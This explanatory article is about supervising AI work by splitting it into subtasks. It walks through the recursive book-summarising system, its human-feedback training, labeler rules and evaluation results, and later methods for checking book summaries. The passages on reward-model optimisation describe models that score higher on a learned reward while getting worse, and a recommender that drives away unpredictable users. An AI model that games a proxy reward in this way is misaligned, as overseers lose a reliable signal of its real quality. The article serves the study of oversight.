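# Checking AI Systems by Checking Their Subtasks

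## Why large pieces of work are hard to check, and the idea of splitting them

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers help someone do or judge the whole task. AI safety researchers study it as a way to supervise work that is too long or too specialised for one person to check whole. For example, someone has to read a book to know whether a summary of it omits an important turn of the plot or gets the ending wrong. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI language model to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they report that it took a person over 12 hours on average to read one book, and more than an hour on top of that to write a summary. They estimate that the time people spent producing 100,000 labels on small pieces of books would have been enough to summarise at most 2,000 whole books.

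Judging a summary of an entire sub-field of science would take expertise as well as time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes that people make from lack of time, attention or care as tractable, and cases where they judge badly even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental. Splitting the work can help when people lack time. It makes up for a lack of skill only if the pieces are easier to judge as well as shorter, which is not guaranteed.

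Both training and evaluation depend on such judgments. A model in training needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones. In a video game, the score provides that signal, but for many useful tasks only a person can. The same judgment is needed again after training to decide whether the model is good enough to use. An unreliable judge does more harm in training than in evaluation, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake.

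Developers may be tempted to replace the judge with a quicker check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its owner cares how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but training has to rely on simpler measures, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. For summaries, the usual substitute was ROUGE, a score that counts how many word sequences from a human-written reference summary appear in the machine's summary. If the reference is "the duke poisons his brother", the summary "his brother poisons the duke" reverses who poisons whom, yet it gets full marks when ROUGE counts single words and half marks when it counts word pairs.

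*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgments on 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that ROUGE became less reliable as the summaries improved. For pairs of summaries from the paper's basic models, ROUGE agreed with human labelers about which was better roughly 57% of the time. For pairs from its improved models, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

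Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI work that people cannot easily evaluate directly. The emphasis has changed since 2016, when the worry was that nobody had time to inspect every training example. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote about systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. The problem also now extends beyond long documents. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

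### The task tree

Wu and colleagues explain decomposition using the example of a research report on climate change interventions. One helpful subtask is to list the most promising interventions. That is still a large job, so it can be split further into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste and how nations might coordinate to avoid a tragedy of the commons.

The whole procedure needs only two operations. "Decompose" means asking for answers to simpler tasks, and "respond" means answering the current task, using the answers to simpler ones if there are any. A model decomposes the task of writing the report, and then the task of making the list. It responds to the food-waste question if it can answer it from the available studies without more help. The model then uses the answers about food waste and coordination to make the list, and uses the list to write the report.

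Decomposition is recursive when subtasks are themselves split, and the resulting tasks form a task tree. The whole task is the root, at the top, and each subtask is a node below it. A leaf task is not split further and works on the original material, such as the studies here or the text of a book. A composition task combines the answers of the subtasks below it. A task's depth is the number of steps down to it from the root, and its height is the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a leaf.

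| Task | Depth | Height | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report | 0 | 2 | Composition (root) |
| List the most promising interventions | 1 | 1 | Composition |
| How effective is reducing food waste? | 2 | 0 | Leaf |
| How can nations coordinate? | 2 | 0 | Leaf |

Splitting the work is meant to reduce how much each judge has to read. One judge checks the food-waste answer by reading some studies on food waste, while another checks the list by reading a few short answers, which they assume are correct.

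### Learning from human feedback

Splitting work into a tree of small tasks still requires a way to turn human opinions about each task into training. The usual method is learning from human feedback, and the book project followed the version described by Stiennon and colleagues. They worked with Reddit posts, which a person can read in about a minute.

Training starts from demonstrations, which are examples of good output written by people. The model learns to imitate them. Next come comparisons. Labelers see a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one, which is usually quicker than writing a summary. From these choices the researchers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. It gives each summary a number r, and training adjusts the numbers so that

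P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the summarising model writes summaries, receives the reward model's score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well. The quantity it maximises has a second term:

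R = r(summary) − β log(p_new / p_old).

Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the summary, p_old is the probability that the original imitation-trained model assigns to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model was not trained on.

The method worked well on short posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation alone. But a reward model only stands in for human judges, and Stiennon and colleagues tested what happened when they optimised against theirs more strongly. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavy optimisation, people's real preferences diverged from the predicted ones, until higher scores went with worse summaries.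 The method also requires labelers who have read the source, and they are scarce when the source is a book.

### Two proposals from 2018

The book project builds on two earlier proposals for getting a training signal on tasks where no unaided person can give one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of them, iterated amplification. A human expert receives a question Q and asks a subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion, and the expert asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert writes an answer A to the original question. The model then trains on the pair (Q, A), learning to produce directly the answer that the expert and the copies produced together.

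At first the model answers at random and the expert does all the work. Once the model has learned to copy the expert's simplest answers, the expert can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model then learns those answers too. Christiano and colleagues did not need the collaboration to be efficient, because if a human and ten copies of the model together do 10% better than a single copy, the single copy can learn from their answers.

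Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on five toy problems. In one, a fixed rule sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the model must find where a given number ends up after the rule is applied many times. The question for 2k steps splits into two: where the number lands after k steps, and where that result lands after k more. The model learned such tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only thousands or tens of thousands of example splits, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers state that the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can split interesting real tasks.

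*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which assumes that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. Suppose a developer wants a model to write a fantasy novel. Feedback takes a long time because somebody has to read each draft. The developer therefore first trains helper models on narrower tasks, namely summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, tracing how the characters develop, and assessing the flow of the prose. A person uses the helpers' reports to rate each draft, and the ratings train the reward model for the writing model. Once trained, the writing model can help a person judge the results of a harder task.

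In iterated amplification, the helpers' answers become material for the answer itself, whereas in recursive reward modelling they help a person judge an answer that another model wrote. A forgotten subquestion in iterated amplification makes the answer poorer, but a forgotten aspect of the evaluation in recursive reward modelling leaves the new model free to do anything on that point. For example, if no helper checks the novel for plagiarism, the model writing it can plagiarise without penalty. This is why Leike and colleagues require the split to be exhaustive.

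The two approaches overlap. Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano and colleagues used imitation. Wu and colleagues say their book-summarising system could count as either approach, depending on whether one sees the summaries of small parts as material for the larger summary or as help for the person assessing it.

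### Three uses of splitting, and what they assume

Descriptions of this work often conflate different purposes. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents both 2018 proposals in one sentence as ways to decompose hard evaluation problems, which describes recursive reward modelling better than iterated amplification. At least three purposes need to be distinguished, because success at one does not imply success at the others.

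One reason to split a task is to produce an answer. Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on this with human participants, called it "factored generation" in *What we do and why* (2019). Participants broke a complex task into easier ones, delegated those, and used the solutions to finish the job. If the result is good, it hardly matters how untidy the way the task was split was.

Another use of the tree is to train a model. The tree supplies the labels, which only need to be modestly better than what the model can already do. In iterated amplification, the developer discards the tree after training, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the finished model will generally not work through the steps its teachers used.

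Splitting can also help with an audit, in which someone outside the team that built a model examines whether a claim about it is true. An auditor needs more than a modest improvement, because a procedure that makes her verdicts 10% better may still leave her unable to say whether the claim holds. The nearest early work is Ought's "factored evaluation", which splits up the judging of finished work. Ought switched to it in March 2019, but participants judged answers and arguments rather than claims about a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws a related distinction between oversight that generates training signals and the position of a person who must decide whether to accept one model's answer. A single tree of subtasks can still serve more than one purpose. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists among the advantages of splitting that people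 can evaluate summaries faster and that a reader can trace an event in a summary back to the original text.

All three uses assume that people or models can do or judge each piece separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates this assumption with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy can delegate to 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The number of workers grows without limit, but none of them thinks about anything for more than 15 minutes. They therefore can't solve a problem that takes a month of study to understand unless someone finds a way to split it into smaller tasks.

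Subtasks can be handled apart even when they have to be done in order. In the number puzzle, the second subquestion needs the answer to the first, and the general procedure that Wu and colleagues describe takes one subtask at a time so that later ones can use earlier results. But the assumption does require each piece to come with everything relevant to it. Suppose one subtask of the climate report estimates the emissions saved by wasting less food, and another estimates the emissions saved by eating less meat. Each estimate may be correct on its own, but a report that adds them can still count some of the same farmland twice, and neither person checking the estimates would have had reason to notice.

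Wu and colleagues call it an open question how far natural tasks can be split in this way. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that support since then for judging work step by step has come mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has an answer that someone can verify immediately. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no such steps.

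## How the book-summarising system splits books and learns from human judgments

A novel does not come in steps that someone can verify at a glance. Wu and colleagues split books by length instead, using a short program that applies the same rule to every book. If a text is short enough, the model summarises it directly. If it is longer, the program cuts it into chunks, the model summarises each chunk, and the program joins the summaries into a new, shorter text, which the model summarises in turn. The process ends when one summary covers the whole book. In outline:

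```
summarise(text, depth):
    if text is short enough:
        material = text
    else:
        material = (empty)
        for each chunk of text, in order:
            add summarise(chunk, depth + 1) to material
    summary = model(earlier[depth], material)
    add summary to earlier[depth]
    return summary

summarise(whole book, 0)
```

The procedure calls itself on every chunk, working through the book from front to back. For each depth, it keeps a list called `earlier` of the summaries the model has already written at that depth. The model receives part of that list along with the material it has to summarise.

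The two general operations are "decompose" and "respond". The model learns only "respond", because the program does all the splitting. Summarising a passage and summarising a set of summaries are very similar tasks, so one model can do both. Wu and colleagues first trained separate models for the leaves and the level above them, then found that a single model worked better.

The program is designed to split a book into chunks of similar length and to cut at blank lines or chapter breaks, though it doesn't always do so. It ignores the plot. A random number affects where the cuts fall, so two runs on the same book can produce different trees. Wu and colleagues found that changing this number alone made a significant difference to the summaries.

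### The tree for an average book

The model came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models and could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 2,048 tokens make roughly 1,500 English words. The training books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words, so the model could take in less than 2% of a typical book at once.

Each leaf contains about 600 tokens of the book, and an average book has about 200 leaves. Each node at height 1 joins 10 to 13 leaf summaries, so there are about 20 of these nodes. Higher nodes join up to 8 summaries, sometimes as few as 2. With at most 8 summaries per node, 20 summaries need at least three nodes at height 2, and the root at height 3 can join their summaries. Trees usually reach height 3 and rarely go higher.

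| Height | Tasks in an average book | Material for each task | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | About 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 (root) | 1 | About 3 summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens |

Each step is meant to shorten its material by a factor of 5 to 10, though the factor is usually lower at the top, where there may be little to join. The system cuts off any summary that exceeds its length limit, but most stay below it. Summaries at height 2 and above were typically much closer to 192 tokens, which was their limit until Wu and colleagues raised it partway through the project.

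If every summary were as long as allowed, a 120,000-token book would shrink to 25,600 tokens of leaf summaries, then 3,840 tokens at height 1, 1,152 at height 2 and 384 at the root. Someone who compares the final summary with the three summaries below it therefore reads about 1% as much text as someone who reads the book.

A shorter work makes a smaller tree. *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet* from OpenAI's demonstration page. The system condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totalling 692 words, and finally into one summary of 116 words. The three steps shortened the text by factors of 4.4, 8.4 and 6, for an overall factor of 219.

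### Previous context

A passage from the middle of a novel rarely explains who its characters are. To provide some of this missing information, Wu and colleagues gave the model "previous context", meaning earlier summaries from the same depth of the tree, in order. When the model summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it also receives the most recent summaries of pages 1 to 4. The input contains these summaries, a separator, the text to summarise, and then "TL;DR:", which is short for "too long; didn't read" and often introduces a summary online. If the input is too long for the window, the system drops the oldest summaries first.

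Previous context consists of summaries because the context window is small. A leaf task needs 600 tokens for its passage and up to 128 for the new summary, which leaves about 1,320. That is enough for ten full-length earlier summaries, which cover about 6,000 tokens of the book, while the original text would cover only 1,320. Wu and colleagues tried including unsummarised earlier text, and those versions did worse.

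There is less space higher up. Thirteen leaf summaries of 128 tokens take up 1,664 tokens, and the new summary may need 192 more. That leaves 192 tokens, enough for one earlier summary from height 1, although shorter summaries leave more room.

Previous context also gives mistakes a second way to spread. If the model confuses two characters in one summary, the error can enter the higher-level summary built from it. It can also enter the summaries of later passages, because the model reads the earlier summary as background.

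### One round of training

Before a labeler can work on a node above the leaves, the summaries below it have to exist. Having people write them all would have been prohibitively expensive, so Wu and colleagues used the best model they had at the time. A round of training then ran as follows:

1. The best available model summarises books from the leaves upwards, which produces the material for each node.
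2. The researchers sample a node from a tree.
3. Labelers either write a summary of that node's material or compare two summaries of it by the model in training.
4. The model learns from the written summaries by imitation, which researchers call behavioural cloning, and from the comparisons by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

The last step follows Stiennon and colleagues, including their penalty for drift. Wu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.02 in most runs. The penalty also encourages the model to vary its output rather than settle on one pattern.

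Wu and colleagues encountered that problem. They considered starting each round of reinforcement learning from the model the previous round produced. But reinforcement learning made the output less varied, and at one point the model strongly favoured summaries that began with a character's name followed by "reflects". So they started every run from the latest imitation-trained model and measured drift from it too.

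They also tested whether comparisons were worth collecting, using leaf tasks and a model with 6 billion parameters. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the model did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Imitating written summaries brought diminishing returns, so once the model was reasonably good, it gained more from further comparisons than from further summaries.

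### A separate reward for each node

In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch of behaviour that a reward applies to. Each summary in the book system is its own episode. The reward model scores the summary, and the score affects only how the summarising model learns to do that one task. During training, the model uses summaries from lower in the tree to write the ones above them, but the score for a higher summary doesn't count towards the reward for the lower ones.

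For example, suppose a leaf summary omits a letter that later decides the ending. The summary's reward depends on how important the letter seemed from that passage and the previous context. Results higher up the tree cannot lower that reward, so the model does not learn from the final summary that it should have kept the letter.

Wu and colleagues used separate rewards because each of their labels applied to a single node. *ReSum* (2025) is a later method for AI agents that search for information and periodically summarise their own history. It instead computes one reward for the whole run and applies it to every segment between summaries. This gives early segments credit for a good final result, but it also credits segments that contributed nothing.

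Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, identify this difficulty of assigning credit as a serious obstacle when a model has to keep updating a summary over a long text or conversation. They reward each update according to an estimate of how much information the summary carries about what came before. Their method is cheaper because it needs no human preference labels. However, a person comparing two summaries also judges which information matters, and the amount of information retained only approximates that judgment.

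Wu and colleagues left open whether longer episodes, covering more of a tree, would work better. With longer episodes, the model would train on inputs more like those it receives in use. But the same amount of computing would cover fewer trees, and the model's output would move further from the examples used to train the reward model.

### The order of training

The model writes the inputs to its own later tasks, so each round of training changes those inputs. For example, labelers might compare height-1 summaries based on the current model's leaf summaries. After training on those comparisons, the model writes different leaf summaries, so its next height-1 tasks contain text different from the text it trained on. The effect is stronger later in a book and especially higher in the tree, because more of the input there comes from the model.

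Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the inputs it receives. The term comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which focuses mainly on algorithms that benefit from the change. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

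In the book system, the shift made learning harder. No reward passes between nodes, so training doesn't reward the model for writing leaf summaries that make its own later tasks easier. This is one advantage of separate rewards, though they also prevent the model from learning which details matter later.

To limit the shift, Wu and colleagues trained the lower and earlier parts of the tree first, in three phases:

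- First leaves: the 10 to 13 leaf tasks at the start of each book, which cover its first 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.
- First subtree: the same leaves and the height-1 task that joins their summaries.
- Full tree: tasks from anywhere in the book, sampled by choosing a depth at random and then a task at that depth.

They moved on once the summaries looked good enough, without a fixed test. The order also saved labelers' time, since judging a summary of summaries that make no sense is of little use. As a result, labelers worked only on the openings of books for much of the project.

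Choosing a depth first gives the few tasks near the root far more weight than they would have if every task were equally likely to be chosen. In the full-tree phase, leaves were only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks, although they make up about nine tenths of an average tree.

The researchers did not systematically measure how much harm the shift did, but they found that extra training on leaf tasks generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. At that level, the benefit of better leaf summaries thus seems to have outweighed the harm from unfamiliar input.

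### What the labelers judged

Labelers judged each summary mainly on coverage, accuracy and coherence. A summary has good coverage if it includes what is important and leaves out minor details. It is accurate if the passage supports everything in it, and coherent if it makes sense on its own. Higher up the tree, labelers also considered abstraction, which means describing larger developments and themes where possible instead of listing events. They decided for themselves how much weight to give abstraction.

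To help the summaries fit together, each one also had to follow on from the previous context and make clear whom each pronoun referred to. Writers marked anything they were unsure of in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]".

People may prefer a longer summary simply because it contains more. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues had this bias. When labelers edited a summary to improve it and also made it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. To counter this bias, Wu and colleagues told labelers comparing summaries of different lengths, such as 100 and 200 tokens, to choose the one that made better use of its length. With this rule, length had no significant effect on judged quality.

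The most important rule was that labelers judged a summary only against the direct input to its node. That input is a passage of the book for a leaf, and the joined summaries from the level below for a composition task, whether or not those summaries are accurate to the book.

Suppose a duke poisons his brother, but a leaf summary has the brother poisoning the duke. If the height-1 summary repeats the mistake, a labeler who follows the rule will find it accurate, because its direct input supports it. The labeler should mark down a height-1 summary that gets the murder right, because it contradicts that input. A favourable judgment on a composition task therefore means that the model summarised its input well, but the summary may still misstate the book.

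The same applies to the reward model, which learns from these judgments. At the root, it predicts how people would rate a summary of a few other summaries. Reading those summaries instead of the book saves the judge time, but errors in them can mislead the judge.

For the first leaves, labelers usually did all the tasks from a book in a row, which saved time because they already had the story in mind. As a result, they sometimes remembered details that the model hadn't been given. Wu and colleagues list this among their mistakes because the labelers and the model were no longer doing quite the same task.

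### The alternative that Wu and colleagues preferred

Wu and colleagues would have liked to judge every summary against all the original text it covers. Labelers would then have used the lower-level summaries as an aid, and could have consulted the original text if they found those summaries confusing or contradictory. At the root, the reward model would have predicted how well the summary covered the whole book. They thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors from level to level, especially if the model could also answer questions about the text.

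They said they chose the simpler version because their models could take in too little text, and because the alternative would have complicated the software and made the labelers' job somewhat harder. The limit on text was severe. In an average tree, each node at height 2 covers about 40,000 tokens of the book, roughly twenty times what fitted into the model's context window. The model could not have taken in all the text its summary was supposed to cover, although a labeler could have looked up a page.

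By 2025, researchers were using the same split-and-merge scheme by prompting existing models rather than training them for the task. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) also gave the model selected passages from the source at each merging step, either alongside the summaries or in place of them. The passages were about as long as the summaries, so they were still a small sample of the source. Ou and Lapata tested this on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 books, using Llama 3.1 models with a window of 128,000 tokens.

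The versions with passages outperformed the ordinary scheme on almost every measure. The version that most often scored best kept the summaries and added sentences that a separate program had picked out as important. These results suggest that access to the source helps a model write better summaries, but they don't show how much it would help a human judge, because Ou and Lapata scored the summaries with automatic measures.

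### How much time the method saves

For a leaf task, Wu and colleagues estimate 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading, writing a summary takes 6.5 minutes and making a single comparison takes 4. Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, pair by pair, to make better use of the reading time. By these estimates, the three comparisons take 7 minutes in total, or about 2.3 minutes each. In practice, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, less than a third of the time needed to read a passage and write a summary.

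Across the tree, writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, while reading and summarising a whole book took over 13 hours. Thirteen hours is 52 times 15 minutes, which is consistent with the saving of "over 50 times" that Wu and colleagues report.

That figure compares the human time needed to label one node with the time needed to summarise one book. The two training examples are not equally informative, because a whole-book summary contains evidence about which details matter in the end, which a label on a single passage cannot provide. However, Wu and colleagues expected that a model would find it much harder to learn from whole-book summaries, because it would have to connect a short summary to an extremely long text. They did not try a straightforward version of this, which they thought would probably have been infeasible.

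There are also ways to collect whole-book summaries with less work. One person could read a book once and write several summaries of it, but when Wu and colleagues tried this, their labelers found it difficult to write distinct summaries. Published study guides are another source, but they cover too few books. One earlier collection contained 439 books with summaries.

Labeling a node takes little time because the labeler reads only that node's material, and training can draw nodes from many different books. Someone who wants to check the summary of one particular book doesn't get the same saving. Reading the 200 leaves of an average book at 2.5 minutes each would take more than eight hours, not counting the time needed to judge the summaries.

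## What the book summaries scored, where they failed, and how book summaries are checked now

Wu and colleagues could train the book model with judgments of single nodes, but to learn whether its finished summaries were good, they needed people who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all published too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's summaries and the models' on a scale from 1 to 7. The labelers agreed on the relative quality of model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time.

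Wu and colleagues tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size, they tested one version trained only to imitate written summaries, one trained with reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and one trained with reinforcement learning on the full tree. Each version wrote three summaries of every book.

Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. According to OpenAI, 6 was about the average score of a human-written summary. Most of the model's summaries scored 4 or lower, and its average was well below that of humans. Reinforcement learning gave significantly better results than imitation alone at this size, but the gain was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models.

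One summary that scored 2, of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, shows the kind of errors the model made. In the novel, a girl called Finn dies in a car crash and watches as a ghost while her family and friends cope. In the summary, the crash kills Finn's best friend, Mo, who actually survives it, and Mo later attends a wedding. The summary also makes Finn's brother, Oz, the brother of Vance, who is really her sister's boyfriend. Someone who hasn't read the novel may notice that a dead character attends a wedding, but couldn't tell that Oz is in the wrong family.

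Labelers reported confusion between characters more than any other problem. They also found that the model often missed the point of a story and included minor details instead. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he became president. The model gave too much space to early parts of books, and it handled flashbacks and changes of scene badly. Many summaries read like lists of events. Non-fiction was easier for the model, and all six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked in the top 11 by average rating.

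Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries from any individual subtask. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because mistakes from every level end up in the final summary. The scores also measure different things, because labelers judged composition tasks against the summaries below them rather than against the book.

### Why training on the full tree did not help

The first-subtree model's reinforcement learning covered only the openings of books, but the model's whole-book summaries were about as good as those of the full-tree model. Its training on a few opening chapters carried over to later chapters and to higher levels of the tree, neither of which that training had covered.

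This could make training cheaper, but it also means that feedback on the higher levels, which matter most for oversight, brought no visible benefit. The last 175-billion-parameter model, which had more full-tree training, was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. They had tuned the largest models very little because each run was expensive. The labels for higher tasks were also less reliable, since labelers agreed less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent. The model therefore gets a weaker signal if it is trained on the upper levels before the lower summaries are good enough.

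The choice of training tasks may have been wrong too, because it gave leaves much less weight than they have when the model summarises a book. The best full-tree model was better than the first-subtree model at higher tasks and worse at lower ones, as you would expect if it had been trained too little on leaves. But the last model scored worse at every height, which too little training on leaves doesn't explain well.

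The imitation-trained model and the reward model had not become significantly worse at lower-level tasks, so Wu and colleagues suspected the reinforcement learning stage, but they could not rule out a bug in the code or chance differences between runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether feedback near the root is of little use or whether they used it badly.

### Tests on books the model may have known

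Wu and colleagues also used two public tests. One of them, BookSum, is a collection of well-known books with summaries from study-guide websites. On ROUGE, the word-overlap score, the 175-billion-parameter models beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points. They also did much better on BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words in context, scoring 0.18 against 0.06 for the best earlier system. Both scores measure similarity to a reference summary and can miss errors in the plot.

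NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and film scripts. Wu and colleagues tested whether their summaries contained enough information to answer these questions by giving a question-answering model the summaries instead of the original text. The best version scored 21.6 on one form of ROUGE, while the best earlier system, which searched the text for relevant passages, scored 32.0. OpenAI corrected its first claim about these results after learning of the earlier work.

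The researchers then tried GPT-3 as the question-answering model. With no summary at all, it beat all previously reported results on every measure except one, where it came very close. GPT-3 had evidently learned a lot about these stories in training, so a correct answer from such a model doesn't show that the answer was in the summary. This is less of a problem for the main test, because the smaller model used there did badly when given an empty summary.

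Knowledge from training also got into the summaries. One summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. When the researchers changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still rendered "you-know-who" as Voldemort. It is hard to tell whether a correct summary of a famous book came from the passage or from training, so several later studies use new books.

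### What cutting the text lost

Some errors came from splitting the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the leaf task contained only a short passage, and the model's summary said he asked for "her hand in marriage".

A labeler who saw only the same passage could easily have accepted this summary. Summaries higher in the tree are also likely to repeat the error, because a summary of a romance should include a marriage proposal. In this case, though, the missing information was close by, so a longer passage might have prevented the mistake.

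A longer passage helps less with a detail that becomes important only much later. In a detective novel, a muddy boot in chapter 2 may identify the murderer in chapter 30. The boot looks trivial when the model summarises chapter 2, so the model leaves it out. When the model reaches chapter 30, it can refer only to its earlier summaries, which don't mention the boot.

A book summary can miss a main theme even if the model knows how the book ends. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details across many chapters. Each detail is too minor to include in a good chapter summary, so the book summary lacks the theme even though no chapter summary contains an obvious mistake. Wu and colleagues thought that a model that learned how to split each book might avoid some losses of information, but perhaps not the loss of such themes.

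An experiment suggests that the model could have kept more relevant information if it had been told what to look for. Wu and colleagues reran the summary tree for 100 NarrativeQA questions, including the question at every step and asking for relevant information. The final texts correctly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries, but these figures are rough because the sample was small and the researchers marked the answers themselves.

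This method requires a new pass through the whole book for every question, and somebody has to think of the question first. A reader who knows how the detective novel ends can ask where the murderer's boots appear, but someone checking the summary without having read the book doesn't know to ask that.

### Checking whether a summary makes sense

By 2023, researchers could get usable book summaries by prompting existing models, but they still had to evaluate them. The easiest way is to judge a summary without the book, looking only for places where it is confusing or contradicts itself.

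*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) did this for 100 recent books, averaging 190,000 tokens each, and compared two ways of using a model. Hierarchical merging is the tree method. In incremental updating, the model summarises the first chunk, then revises that summary after each further chunk and shortens it whenever it gets too long. The model therefore has a summary of the story so far when it reads each new chunk.

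Four experienced proofreaders marked every confusing passage in GPT-4's summaries and wrote down the question it raised. In one summary, a man called Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia. The proofreader asked how that was possible, since Cynthia seemed to be the brothers' mother. The proofreaders marked 353 problems in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. The most common were omissions, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies.

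Chang and colleagues then prompted GPT-4 to look for the same kinds of problem, one sentence at a time. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds no problems. When people reviewed the problems GPT-4 had marked, they agreed with 78.2% of them, about the same as the 79.7% for problems marked by human annotators. The researchers didn't measure how many problems GPT-4 or the human annotators had missed.

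| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Score with merging | Score with updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

With small chunks, merging gave more coherent summaries than updating. Updating is harder because the model must decide at every step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the summary. An average book in this collection has about 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so the model has to revise its summary over 90 times. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, it revises only twice, and updating is no longer at a disadvantage. Larger chunks made no such difference to merging.

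The annotators did not always prefer the more coherent summary. When they compared GPT-4's summaries in pairs, they preferred the level of detail from updating 83% of the time and from merging 11% of the time. Overall, they chose merging 54% of the time and updating 44%.

A summary can also be coherent but wrong. Claude 2's summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning* names the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari. The summary itself need not reveal the error, so a score that doesn't use the book can't detect it.

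### Checking each claim against the book

To check a summary's accuracy, somebody has to compare it with the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) reduced the cost by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. The 14 annotators covered 26 novels published in 2023 and 2024. Five models summarised each novel by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The annotators marked each claim as accurate, inaccurate, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations from the book where they could.

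Wu and colleagues' book-summarising system split the source, so a judge had less to read. Kim and colleagues instead split the finished summary, so the judge had a more precise question to answer but still needed to know the whole book. Some annotators said that only the entire text would be adequate evidence for broad claims, such as those about an author's style.

| Summarising model | Chunk size (tokens) | Accurate claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
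|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% |

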